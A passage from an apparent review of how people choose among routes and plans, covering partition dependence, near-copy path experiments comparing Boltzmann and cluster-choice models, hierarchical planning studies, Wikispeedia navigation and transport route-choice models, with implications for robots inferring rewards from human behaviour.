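| An even split across brackets | 83.3% | 16.7% |

People wanted to give more to poorer families, since they gave them more than an even split would. But the arbitrary brackets still shifted almost half the budget. In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues showed 98 people both sets of brackets and had them assign themselves to one by the last digit of their student number. The effect remained, even though everyone could see that the brackets were arbitrary. *Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) also replicated the financial aid result in a preregistered online study of 607 people.

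Fox and colleagues found a similar effect when people divided donations among one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund got 21% when all five funds appeared in a single list, and 55% when the four local funds were grouped under one "local" heading. This comparison calls for caution, partly because people who saw the heading had to divide 100% between international and local, and then another 100% among the local funds. Leonardo Cohen, in a review published with Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), suspects that many people misunderstand this second step.

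These results are hard to explain with any model that has a fixed choice set. The families and charities are the same in both conditions, so a Boltzmann model over families predicts no change, and so does a cluster model whose clusters depend only on the features of the alternatives. The grouping must depend partly on how the researchers present the task.

But dividing a budget is not much like walking around an obstacle. Someone with money to distribute can give a little to everyone, and may think it fair to do so, whereas a walker has to take a single route. Fox and colleagues also found in two later studies that the effect is weaker in people with relevant experience or strong preferences, and a person crossing their own kitchen may have both.

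The study that used physical groups also failed to replicate. Fox and colleagues put four kinds of sweets into three bowls, two with one kind each and one with two kinds, and asked people to take five sweets. People who spread their choices evenly over the kinds would take an average of 2.5 sweets from the two single-kind bowls combined, while people who spread them evenly over the bowls would take 3.3. The average in the original study was between the two. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2017), in *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, ran the task three times with adults, the third time with the same sweets and bowl colours as the original, and found averages of 2.50, 2.59 and 2.49. The mean across all 219 adults was 2.52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 2.7, so the bowls can't have had much influence.

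Eighty children took 2.70 on average, a small apparent effect of the bowls. The average was 2.55 without the five children who took five sweets of the same kind, all from single-kind bowls. Reichelson and colleagues suggest the original result may have been due to chance, weaker preferences, or tired students doing the task in the middle of an hour of other experiments.

### Grouping when people choose only one thing

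A walker takes one path at a time, so the most relevant studies of partition dependence are those in which people make a single choice. *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, by Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, reports large effects of grouping on such choices in seven experiments. A tendency to spread things evenly can't explain these effects, because it can't affect a single choice.

In one of the seven experiments, 299 people chose from menus of six items in two categories, such as three animal charities and three environmental ones. Each menu gave every item in one category its own line and put the other three items together on a single line, with all the names visible. People were 36 percentage points more likely to choose from a category when its items were listed separately. If they had picked one of the four lines at random, and then an item from it, the difference would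 have been 50 points; if they had picked at random from the six items, or from the two categories, it would have been zero. The average effect across all seven experiments was 28 points.

The experiment most similar to choosing among paths on a map used six gambles, each with its own pie chart. Everyone saw the same charts, and only the borders around them differed. When one border enclosed the three riskier gambles, 7% of people chose one of them, compared with 22% when each had its own border (p = 0.005).

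Tannenbaum and colleagues first considered whether listing items separately makes people pay more attention to them. If so, the effect should reverse for unpleasant things, since dwelling on a chore makes it less appealing. The effect didn't reverse, as 82% of people chose an indoor chore when those chores were listed separately, compared with 44% when the chores shared a line.

A better explanation is that people infer from the menu what others choose. Participants estimated that items were more popular when the menu listed them separately, and these estimates statistically accounted for about half the effect in one experiment. In another, some participants estimated the popularity of each category before they saw the menu, so they had less to infer from the grouping. The effect fell from 41 points to 29.

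A room with an obstacle gives no such hint about what is popular, because nobody has drawn borders in it to reflect what most walkers do. To the extent that partition dependence comes from people guessing what is popular, it is evidence about how they choose from menus rather than how they move. But the guesses don't seem to explain all of it, and the experiment with the borders shows that small changes to a display can triple an alternative's share, which is a concern for any study in which participants choose paths from a picture.

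Brenner, Rottenstreich and Sood (1999), in *Comparison, Grouping, and Preference*, suggest another reason grouping can lower an alternative's share. When options have advantages and disadvantages relative to each other, comparing them makes each one less attractive, and people compare options within a group more than across groups. This could affect a choice between an arm movement that is fast but close to the laptop and one that is slow but safe. It should matter less for near-copies of the same path, which have few advantages over each other.

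### Three ways to go right

Bobu and colleagues directly tested how people choose among paths when some are near-copies. They recruited 80 paid participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each a grid map with an obstacle in the middle and several routes from start to goal. Participants had to choose a short route that avoided the obstacle.

Each person saw one of two maps. The control group's map had one route on the left and its mirror image on the right, equally long and in the same colour. A third, longer route went through the obstacle and served as an attention test, since choosing it suggested that a person had not read the instructions. Three of the 80 people failed the test, and Bobu and colleagues excluded them. The other group's map was the same but had two more routes on the right, with the same colour, length and number of turns as the one already there.

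In the control group, 47.5% of people went left. Bobu and colleagues used this figure to account for any general preference for one side, since they could not know what reward each route had for the participants. The control figure implies that the left route was 0.90 times as desirable as the right one. With three equally desirable routes on the right, the Boltzmann model then predicts that 0.90/(0.90 + 3), or 23%, of people will go left.

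For LESS, they gave the left route a density of one and each right-hand route a density of three, so its prediction stays at 47.5%. They set these densities by hand, so the study tests pure cluster choice, not whether the kernel or the method for choosing σ would group the routes correctly.

Of the 37 people who saw the extra routes, 41% went left. Bobu and colleagues compared this with both predictions:

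| | Boltzmann | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share going left | 23% | 47.5% |
| Chi-square test, left against right | 6.27 (p < 0.05) | 0.72 (p = 0.4) |
| Chi-square test, all four routes | 9.72 (p < 0.05) | 5.76 (p = 0.12) |
| Equivalence bound, left against right | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Equivalence bound, all four routes | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The chi-square tests reject the Boltzmann model but not LESS. With only 37 people, failing to reject a model is weak evidence for it, so Bobu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which finds the smallest margin within which a prediction can be said, at the 5% level, to match the true shares. The margin, measured as a distance between lists of probabilities, was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for the Boltzmann model. For left against right, these distances correspond to differences of about 16 and 28 percentage points. LESS is closer to the true shares, but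 the data can't show that it is very close.

Both models also predict that the three right-hand routes will be equally popular, but participants favoured one of them. Of the 22 people who went right, 12 must have taken the favourite and 5 each of the others, since no other split reproduces all the published test results. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so the preference may not be real. Bobu and colleagues suspect that people cared about something the models leave out, such as distance from the obstacle.

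### How much 77 people can show

The percentages imply that 19 of 40 people went left in the control group and 15 of 37 in the group with extra routes. The published tests treat the control group's 47.5% as exact, although another 40 people might easily have given a different figure. If the true control rate were 57%, the Boltzmann model would predict that 31% go left with the extra routes, and neither observed result would be very surprising.

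Bobu and colleagues don't allow for this, but it is easy to do from the counts. The log odds of going left were ln(19/21), or −0.10, in the control group and ln(15/22), or −0.38, with the extra routes. They therefore fell by 0.28. The Boltzmann model predicts a fall of ln 3, or 1.10, and pure cluster choice predicts none. The standard error of the fall is

√(1/19 + 1/21 + 1/15 + 1/22) = 0.46

The result is then about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction (p about 0.08) and 0.6 from the cluster prediction, so neither model can be rejected at the 5% level. The data still favour cluster choice, since they are about four times as probable under the best-fitting cluster model as under the best-fitting Boltzmann model.

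The same numbers give an estimate of λ, which ranges from 0 for pure cluster choice to 1 for the Boltzmann model. The estimate is 0.28/1.10, or about 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 1.1, which includes both models and everything in between. To estimate λ to within 0.2, researchers would need about 650 people in each group.

The prediction of 23% assumes that all three right-hand routes are equally desirable, but people split unevenly among them. Even without this assumption, Luce's rule predicts that the ratio of people on the left route to people on the original right-hand route will stay the same when the other two are added. In the control group, this ratio was 19 to 21. If the most popular right-hand route was the original one, the ratio became 15 to 12, which is 0.6 standard errors from no change. If it was one of the new routes, the ratio became 15 to 5, which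 is 2.0 standard errors from no change (p about 0.05). The case against Luce's rule therefore depends a good deal on which right-hand route was the most popular.

### When people want different things

A larger sample would not solve every problem. Bobu and colleagues say that the control group's ratio gives them predictions whatever people's reward function is, but this is true only if everyone has the same one. Suppose half the participants like going left and half like going right, and every one of them follows the Boltzmann model over exact routes with β equal to 1. The share who go left is then:

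| Extra reward for going to the preferred side | One route on each side | Three routes on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

With an extra reward of 2, 38% of people go left, close to the 41% that Bobu and colleagues observed, even though nobody is choosing between clusters. Only people who are nearly indifferent respond much to extra routes on the right, because those with a strong preference for either side mostly follow it however many routes there are.

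An extra reward of 2 means that each person picks their preferred side 88% of the time when there is one route on each. That may be a strong preference to assume for mirror-image routes on a screen, but an experiment in which each person chooses once can't rule it out. The same doubt applies to Rumelhart and Greeno's experiment, since some of their students presumably wanted to meet a politician and others a film star. Tversky avoided this problem by having each person choose many times, so that he could test Luce's rule on each person's choices separately.

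A robot that infers a reward from one person's demonstrations needs a model of how that person chooses. If individuals follow the Boltzmann model and their choices look like cluster choice only when pooled, the robot should use the Boltzmann model for each person and allow rewards to differ across people.

### What the map leaves open

Because the map showed every route, the study has some bearing on the account in which people compare single trajectories but think of only a few. If participants looked at all the routes and compared them one by one, extra routes on the right should have drawn people away from the left. The result is evidence against that, but it is as weak as the evidence against the Boltzmann model. The attention test shows only that people avoided a bad route, so someone who noticed a good route on the left and clicked on it at once would have passed.

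Showing participants the routes also meant they had to think of fewer alternatives themselves, so we can't infer from the study how many a person has in mind when no routes are drawn.

The picture may also have created the clusters. Three lines of the same colour, close together on one side of an obstacle, look like a group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people choose riskier gambles less often when those gambles share a border, even though the gambles are the same. If the bunched lines had a similar effect, people would have gone right less often for a reason that has little to do with how they choose their movements. Bobu and colleagues sensibly gave all the good routes the same colour so that colour wouldn't affect the choice, but this left only position to distinguish the routes.

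All of these results come from one map, where the near-copies had the same length and number of turns, so people had little reason to prefer one to another. In a real room, one of the extra routes might be slightly shorter or further from the table edge. The more such differences people care about, the more reason they have to compare individual trajectories, and a single map can't show at what point they start doing so. Bobu and colleagues call the study's choices simplistic and ask for more realistic ones, but note that people's true rewards are hard to know in realistic settings.

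A better version of the experiment would put the near-copies on the right for some choices and on the left for others. Comparing the two arrangements would double the predicted effect, so about 160 people per group would give the same precision as 650 in the original design. If each person made both choices several times, with other maps in between to disguise the repetition, their preference for a side would cancel out. The experimenters could also vary how far apart the extra routes are, and show them one at a time instead of all together, to separate the effect of similarity between the paths from the effect of how they look on the screen.

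## Laboratory experiments on how people divide up a plan

Experiments with near-copies of a route test whether people group whole trajectories, but not whether they also bundle successive steps, as a driver does when a single decision starts the familiar routine "go via work". Psychologists have studied this bundling mostly with mazes, puzzles and imaginary towns.

The claim that people divide up a plan can mean three things. People may represent a task in parts, as when a traveller thinks of a journey as a taxi ride, a flight and a walk. They may choose among the parts, deciding between a taxi and a train without comparing particular sequences of turns. Their feedback may also be about the parts, so that someone who tells a robot chauffeur "that was bad" means the whole ride and not the last corner. An observer needs to know what people choose among to infer a reward from their behaviour,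 and what their comments refer to in order to infer it from those comments. Showing that people represent a task in parts does not answer either question. A chess player, for example, can see the board as a few familiar groups of pieces and still compare single moves when choosing what to play.

### Where people put the bus stop

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, had 40 people learn the layout of an imaginary town with ten locations, each next to three others. Participants never saw a map and only practised picking out each location's neighbours, for at least 40 minutes. Then they chose a site for a bus stop, which they could reach from anywhere in town while making deliveries.

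The town had two halves joined by a single link. After an adjustment for chance, people picked the two locations at the ends of that link as their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other locations. They had evidently worked out, without being told, that the town had two parts.

People asked about bus stops are likely to pick a central place anyway, so Solway and colleagues dropped that question in two smaller experiments. The new town had one bottleneck, a location that every route between its two halves passed through. When ten people had to name any one location on the shortest route between two places, they tended to name the bottleneck. Another 21 people judged whether a given location lay on the route, and they answered faster when it was the bottleneck. So people seem to think of the bottleneck before they fill in the other steps. But this is still evidence about representation,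 because people had to pass through the bottleneck however they planned.

A fourth experiment did involve a choice. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solway and colleagues' theory divides the puzzle into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Some problems have two equally short solutions, one that crosses between regions once and one that crosses twice. Of 35 participants, 17 mostly took the solution with one crossing and 7 mostly took the other. This suggests a preference for fewer crossings, but a two-sided sign test on those counts gives p of about 0.06. Because the solutions were equally long, the experiment also can't show whether people would accept a longer solution to make planning easier.

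### When a subgoal is worth a detour

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, describe someone who wants to walk from work to the post office and has rarely done so. This person could work out the best route from scratch, or head for a café they know, roughly on the way, and work out the rest from there. They might choose the café route, even if it is a little longer, because it takes less thought to plan.

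This is a resource-rational argument, meaning that it counts time and effort spent thinking as a cost. A subgoal is worth using when the planning it saves outweighs the loss from a slightly worse route. Correa and colleagues give a whole set of subgoals, Z, the value

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) · max(−E[steps taken + planning time])

Here p(s, g) is how often the person has to get from s to g, and E averages over the ways the search might turn out. The maximum is over all sequences of subgoals from Z, including the empty sequence. The best set of subgoals is the one with the highest V.

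A rough calculation shows when subgoals are worth using. Suppose there are three possible moves from every place, and a person plans by checking every sequence of moves of the right length, so a route of n steps takes 3ⁿ checks. Suppose also that a subgoal lies halfway along a route two steps longer than the best one, so the person can plan each half separately.

| Shortest route | Checks without the subgoal | Checks with it | The subgoal pays if one check costs more than |
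|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 9 | 18 | It never pays |
| 4 steps | 81 | 54 | 0.07 of a step |
| 8 steps | 6,561 | 486 | 0.0003 of a step |

If the argument is right, people should therefore plan finely when the trip is short, when extra steps carry a large penalty, or when no convenient subgoal lies near the best route. The effect of practice is harder to predict. Practice makes thinking ahead easier, which favours fine planning, but it also gives people routines that take almost no planning.

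Limits on memory strengthen the case for subgoals. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* reports simulations of planners that tend to lose their place in a long sequence of imagined steps. Those that could jump from subgoal to subgoal reached the goal, while those that had to imagine every step could fail to reach it.

The predictions also depend on how people search. A subgoal slows down someone who wanders at random until they reach the goal, because they would often have reached it without passing through the subgoal. Finding the best subgoals by trying every possible set takes more work than solving the original task, so people must be using some shortcut.

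Correa and colleagues recruited 806 people online to find out which places people use as subgoals. Each participant learned one of 30 networks of eight places by making trips through it, seeing only the connections from their current location. Then, for ten trips, they named a place they would visit on the way and a place they would set as a subgoal.

Correa and colleagues' own theory, combined with a search that tries all routes of one step, then all routes of two, and so on, predicted the answers best among the theories based on ideal planning. A simpler measure, betweenness centrality, did better still. It measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. It makes nearly the same predictions as the theory, so people may be using something like it as a shortcut. How often people had visited each place predicted their answers less well, so they weren't just naming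 the places they had visited most.

This is strong evidence about which subgoals people name, but much weaker evidence that subgoals determine the routes they take. The instructions during the trips told people that "It might be helpful to set subgoals", so the experiment can't show how often people would use them unprompted. Correa and colleagues also found that, on trips with several equally short routes, people went through the place they later named as a subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had picked a shortest route at random. The difference is statistically reliable but small. They point out that the trips and the questions were minutes apart, which probably weakened the link between the routes people took and the subgoals they named.

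The answers also don't prove that people weigh the effort of planning against the effort of walking. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks trained to navigate such networks of places tend to choose similar subgoals. Experience with many trips might be enough to produce this tendency in people too.

### Taking the long way round

Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, provide the best evidence that how people divide up a task changes which route they take. On their account, people group places that belong together, plan a route from group to group, and only then work out the steps inside the group they are in. Searching a billion places directly takes about a billion units of time and memory, while planning with nine levels of nested groups takes about 19. But such a planner stores only one crossing between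 any two groups, so it can miss a shortcut.

In their first experiment, 87 people travelled around an imaginary underground line with ten stations in a ring, numbered here from 1 to 10. Three quarters of the training trips went from 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 10 to 7, and the rest were random. This should have led people to group the stations as 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. They then had to go from 6 to 1, which takes five steps in either direction. The route through station 5 crosses between groups once, while the route through station 7 crosses twice. Of the 87 people, 58 set off towards station 5 (p = 0.003).

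The second experiment removed station 10, so that going by station 7 took only four steps. One group of participants had training trips like those in the first experiment, which favoured the longer route. Another had trips that favoured the shorter route, and a control group had random trips. Tomov and colleagues give the count only for the participants whose training favoured the longer route, but their test results imply the other two:

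| Training trips | People who set off on the longer route |
|---|---|
| Favoured the longer route | 53 of 78 (68%) |
| Random | 42 of 87 (48%) |
| Favoured the shorter route | 32 of 76 (42%) |

People's preference for the longer route came from the training trips, but an observer who inferred a reward from these choices could wrongly attribute it to something along the route. Suppose the observer assumes that people compared the two complete routes, that each step has a reward of −1, and that β is 1. To explain why 68% of people chose the longer route, the observer has to conclude that something along it is worth about 1.75 steps to them. The stations were named after cities, but the experimenters shuffled the names for each participant, so a liking for particular names can't explain the result.

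Further experiments rule out some simpler explanations. People might have gone towards station 5 because they had often travelled between 5 and 6 and linked the two in memory. Tomov and colleagues trained another 127 people on trips that put more group boundaries on that side, and these people came to prefer station 7. When the training switched to the original trips, the preference reversed. The main findings also held when participants could see the whole map, so the results weren't due to mistakes about which stations were connected.

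Still, the control group split almost evenly between the two routes, so many people either didn't notice the extra step or didn't mind it. The experiment therefore shows that grouping can change a close decision, but not that people would walk much further for an easier plan. Tomov and colleagues also recorded only the first move, because the trip ended there. Someone who planned every step individually but disliked passing between groups would make the same choice.

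### Reusing pieces of old plans

People can also build units out of their own past plans. In an experiment reported in *Interplay of Approximate Planning Strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015), participants moved between six states and won or lost points with each move. Most moves won or lost few points, but three lost 70 and one won 140. Starting from a random state, participants had to plan three to five moves that would earn as many points as possible.

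*How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015), a commentary on the experiment, describes three ways people saved effort. They stopped considering a sequence once it ran into a large loss. They broke the problem into fragments, most of which ended with the move that won 140 points. They also remembered and reused fragments that had worked. Different people reused different fragments, depending on what they happened to do early on. Huys and colleagues describe these fragments as "novel complex actions or 'options'", which are the unit of choice that BIHRL assumes.

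These habits made people's choices slightly worse. From one state, the best sequence of five moves won 140 points twice and lost 70 three times, for a total of 70. Participants most often chose the second-best sequence, worth 60. They may have had exactly the goal the experimenters gave them, and stopped looking at the best sequence because it began with a loss. An observer who assumed that they had compared all complete sequences might conclude instead that they hated large losses more than the points implied.

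This experiment comes closer than the bus stops to showing that people choose among multi-step units, because the fragments help to explain which moves they made. But the large win was an obvious place to end a fragment, and Daniel and colleagues wonder whether people would divide the task as well without it. The reused fragments also differ from person to person, which makes BIHRL harder to apply because an observer would need to know someone's history to know their options.

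People also seem to group physical movements into units. Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2026), in *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements*, analysed the hand paths of 20 people as they pointed at a series of large targets. The shapes of the paths suggested that people organised simple movements into longer sequences without the long training that earlier experiments had needed. This matters for learning from demonstrations of arm movements. But the evidence concerns how people carry out a sequence, and they may still have compared several exact movements before starting.

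### A simpler map can still have single steps

People can also make planning easier by leaving things out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, suggest that people plan with a construal, a mental version of the task that contains only some of its details. They give a construal c the value

VOR(c) = U(π꜀) − |c|

VOR stands for value of representation, and |c| is the number of details in the construal. The plan π꜀ is the best one for the simplified task, and U is how well that plan works in the real task. Including an obstacle is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the plan enough.

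In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes, each with a different arrangement of seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the theory. In a later experiment with 78 people, some obstacles were far from the best route but still important for planning it. The theory predicted which obstacles people would remember, and it explained their answers better than any of ten alternatives, including several based on step-by-step search.

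This is good evidence that people simplify what they represent, but they simplify the obstacles rather than the steps. In Ho and colleagues' model, a person who has forgotten half the obstacles still plans one square at a time through the remaining maze, so the unit of choice can still be a single step.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, go further and propose that step-by-step planning produces the simplification. They point out that working out an obstacle's value beforehand would require planning with the full maze, the effort the simplification was supposed to save. In their model, a person imagines moving one step at a time, looks for obstacles just ahead, and only then adds them to the mental map. Obstacles that haven't mattered for a while may drop out again.

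Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine of Ho and colleagues' maze experiments. In one of the memory tests, the two models' predictions correlated almost equally well with people's answers, at 0.95 and 0.93. The difference was much larger in two experiments where obstacles stayed hidden until a participant moved the mouse over them. The new model's predictions of which obstacles people would uncover correlated with what they did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the older model.

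If Chen and colleagues are correct, someone who first imagines going right may never find out what lies on the left. Their choice set would then depend on which direction they happened to imagine first. This would support the account in which people compare only a few individual trajectories. It would also complicate the work of Banerjee and colleagues, whose method for estimating what drivers overlook builds on Ho and colleagues' theory.

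Eye movements give some evidence in the other direction. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) showed 34 people maps in virtual reality for 15 seconds each, before they steered a boat to two goals hidden among three or six possible places. As the 15 seconds passed, people tended to look closer to the starting point, with shorter jumps and longer pauses. They looked most at the squares that mattered most for keeping parts of the map connected. Gordon and colleagues interpret this as people settling the outline of a plan before its details. That seems plausible, although someone who worked backwards from the goals, one square at a time, might move their eyes similarly.

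### When people plan step by step

The resource-rational argument predicts fine-grained planning in small tasks, and experiments have found it. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, people flew a spaceship between planets for three moves, choosing a safe or a risky action each time. They behaved as if they were searching a tree of single moves, ignoring unlikely branches and sometimes looking fewer than three moves ahead. There were only eight possible sequences of actions, so a subgoal could have saved them little effort.

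How far people look ahead also depends on which rewards vary most. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* compares several environments. Most people looked only a short way ahead when the nearest rewards varied most, and this was the best strategy for that environment. When later rewards varied most, people mainly used strategies that started from the possible final outcomes.

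Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, tested this flexibility on harder problems. Players on a phone traced a path through a grid to collect every gem, without visiting any point twice. Some problems could be solved by always going to the nearest gem. In others, that strategy led to a dead end, and players had to plan up to eight gems ahead. Eluchans and colleagues compared 65 people's first attempts at 90 problems with eight computer planners, each of which looked a different number of gems ahead. In all eight groups of problems, people best matched the planner that looked just far enough ahead to find a solution.

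Part of this match comes from the design, since anyone who collects all the gems at the first attempt can't resemble a planner that is bound to fail. The 65 people were also the more persistent of the 160 recruits, having tried at least 80 of the problems. Still, the result suggests that people don't plan to one fixed depth. It also shows that planning is hard to label as fine or coarse. Eight gems ahead is a long way, but the planners' depth is measured in gems rather than single moves along the grid. The task sets these units, like the items on a warehouse worker's list, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would create units of their own.

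Practice doesn't always make planning coarser either. *Approximate planning in spatial search* cites studies of chess and of Four in a Row, a game of lining up pieces, in which stronger players searched more moves ahead. Chess players rarely meet the same position twice after the opening, so stored sequences are less useful to them than to a commuter who takes the same route every morning, and better search is more useful. An observer therefore can't assume that an expert's unit of choice is a long routine.

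### From plans to feedback

None of these experiments tests whether people's feedback is about parts of a task. Participants acted for themselves or answered questions about routes, and nobody judged or corrected what a robot had done. Correa and colleagues' participants did talk about subgoals, but the researchers had asked them to.

*Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018) comes closest to studying how people instruct a robot. Players of a game called Lightbot write a program that makes a robot walk, jump and turn until it has switched on all the lights. They can define a procedure once and call it many times. Keeping the program compact mattered more to players than saving the robot some actions, so a robot that assumed they wanted each extra action would misunderstand them. But the game supplied the procedures and rewarded compact programs,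 so the experiment shows that people can give instructions in parts, not that they usually have a part in mind when they shove a robot or rate its behavior.

Tomov and colleagues' stations could be used to test this directly. After the training that favours the longer route from 6 to 1, an experimenter could show people one robot that makes the trip in four steps and another that takes five, and ask which did better. If people who took five steps themselves say the four-step robot did better, their own route reflected how they planned rather than what they wanted. In that case, a robot would learn to copy the detour from their trips but not from their comparison.

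## Records of people finding their way

In most planning experiments, the researchers draw a small map and tell people where to go. Records of people navigating for themselves cover networks too large for anyone to compare every route. The most useful records for this question come from a game played on Wikipedia and from car journeys.

### Clicking from article to article

In the online game Wikispeedia, a player gets two random Wikipedia articles and tries to click from the first to the second in as few steps as possible. In *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (2012), West and Leskovec analysed more than 30,000 games on a version of Wikipedia with about 4,000 articles and 120,000 links. One player got from the dik-dik, a small antelope, to Albert Einstein by way of "Water", "Electron" and "Quantum mechanics". These records are unusually good for testing reward inference because the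 game assigns the target, so the researcher knows what the player wanted.

Cundy and Filan used these records to test BIHRL. In their model, each click has a reward of −1 and reaching the target has a reward of 20. Players can choose single clicks, or options that lead to the pages people visited most often in half of the games, such as "United States", "Europe" and "United Kingdom". They choose among clicks and options with a β of 0.4 and carry out an option with a β of 3.

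Adding options halved the negative log likelihood of the games used for fitting. This is the same as taking the square root of the probability, which would raise a probability of 1 in 25 per click to 1 in 5. The best fit used about 150 options. Without options, changing the noise parameter β made almost no difference, so the simpler model's worse fit wasn't just due to a badly chosen noise level.

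Cundy and Filan then tested how well the model could infer a player's target in the other half of the games. After seeing the first few clicks, the model had to pick the real target from two articles. The false one was chosen at random from articles at the same distance from the player's current page, so the model couldn't use distance to tell them apart. Average accuracy was 62% without options and 66% with them, so the options removed about a tenth of the errors.

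The gain in accuracy was much smaller than the gain in fit because a model can predict clicks better without learning much about targets. If nearly everyone clicks on "Europe" early, a model that predicts this will fit the games well, but the click reveals little about where a player is going.

West and Leskovec's own method did better than BIHRL. It used hand-designed features, such as how similar two articles' wording is and how many links a page has, and picked the right target 80% of the time after three clicks. BIHRL did about as well as their simplest method, which guesses the article whose wording is most like the current page's.

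### Subgoals or just popular pages?

Cundy and Filan left out games in which the player used the back button, because the available moves would then depend on earlier pages. They also left out paths of more than 20 steps, which were less than 0.3% of the data. The first exclusion matters more, since West and Leskovec found that players used the back button about once every two games. The player heading for Einstein, for example, tried "Atom", didn't find the expected link, and went back. Leaving out such games removes many of the failed plans that could show whether people abandon an option halfway.

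A bigger problem is that the options lead to popular pages. Players tend to click on popular pages, so the options would improve the fit even if players had no subgoals. In West and Leskovec's data, the first click typically took players from a page with about 30 links to one with 80 to 100. A page with many links is useful to players who don't know the way, so they may click on "Europe" without having set out to reach it.

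The same tendency could explain the better guesses about targets. A model that ignores popularity will treat a click on "Europe" as evidence that the target is close to Europe, while a model that accounts for popularity will give that click less weight. A useful comparison would be a model with no options but a bonus for clicking on popular pages. Such a bonus explains why people click on "Europe" when they see the link, but not why they would go through two obscure pages to get there, as someone carrying out an option might.

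The model without options also assumes that players know the whole network, but real players see only the links on the current page and have to guess the rest. Cundy and Filan suggest that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly. That may be true, but it is partly a claim about what players know, and a player who compared single clicks but knew only which pages link to famous topics might play in much the same way.

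West and Leskovec found two other habits that look like coarse planning. In 12 of 14 subject categories, players most often made their last two clicks within the target's category, even though games that ended this way wasted more clicks than average. Players also often passed over a direct link to the target. A player carrying out an option might do this, but West and Leskovec suggest that people don't notice links they don't expect. If so, the players' choice sets were small, and their unit of choice could still have been the single click.

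### When two routes share a road

Drivers' routes overlap a great deal, so transport researchers face the duplicates problem in data from real travellers. A common remedy is the path-size correction, which *A Microscopic Decision Model for Route Choice and Event-Driven Revisions* (2018) credits to work by Moshe Ben-Akiva and Michel Bierlaire in 1999. In its simplest form, the path size of route i is

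PS(i) = Σ (length of a / length of i) · 1/N(a), summing over every road a on the route

where N(a) is the number of routes in the choice set that use road a. The driver then picks route i with probability proportional to PS(i)·exp(R(i)).

Suppose three equally good routes are each 10 kilometres long. The first is separate from the others, while the second and third share 8 kilometres. The first has a path size of 1. The other two have a path size of 0.8 · 1/2 + 0.2 · 1, or 0.6. The probability of the first route is therefore 1/(1 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 0.45, compared with 0.33 in the Boltzmann model. With other amounts of overlap, the results are:

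| Kilometres shared by the second and third routes | Path size of each | Probability of the first route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Path size resembles LESS but defines similarity differently. If the features are length and number of turns, LESS treats two parallel streets that match on both as near-copies, whereas path size treats them as completely separate because they share no stretch of road.

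Path size depends on which routes the researcher lists, though it doesn't need a bandwidth. Suppose the researcher adds a 100-kilometre detour that uses the same 8 kilometres of road. Nobody would take it, but N(a) rises from 2 to 3 on that stretch, and the path sizes of the second and third routes fall to 0.47. The first route's probability rises to 0.52, which is more than it would get if the other two were identical. Some versions reduce this problem by giving long routes less weight in the count.

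Researchers can also raise the path size to a power b and estimate b, which sets the strength of the correction. If n routes use exactly the same roads, their combined weight is n^(1−b) times that of a single route, so 1 − b plays the same role as λ in nested logit. The result is the Boltzmann model at b = 0 and pure cluster choice at b = 1.

### A choice at every junction

Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, model route choice without listing the routes, because a city has too many. In their model, recursive logit, the driver makes a Boltzmann choice at each junction, based on the reward of the next road plus the value of the routes that continue from it. This continuation value has the same form as the value of a nest in nested logit. They show that the model is equivalent to a Boltzmann choice among all possible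 routes, including those with loops.

In *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) use an example to show that modelling a choice among whole routes can give the same probabilities as modelling a choice at each junction. The example has four routes of length 2, 3, 4 and 6, where shorter is better. The Boltzmann model gives the route of length 3 a probability of 0.24. In recursive logit, the driver heads for a junction on that route with probability 0.33 and then turns towards the destination with probability 0.73, so the route's probability is again 0.24. Zimmermann and Frejinger add that the trajectory model of Ziebart and colleagues is equivalent to recursive logit.

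A driver who chooses afresh at every junction can produce the same records as one who chooses a whole route before setting off, and no amount of data on such trips could distinguish them. *Modeling Route Choice with Real-Time Information* (2020) shows that the two models' predictions differ when travel times are random and drivers get information on the way. If one route is better than another whatever the traffic, the model in which drivers choose at each junction predicts probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the model in which they choose in advance. Records of drivers who receive live traffic reports might therefore distinguish the two kinds of driver.

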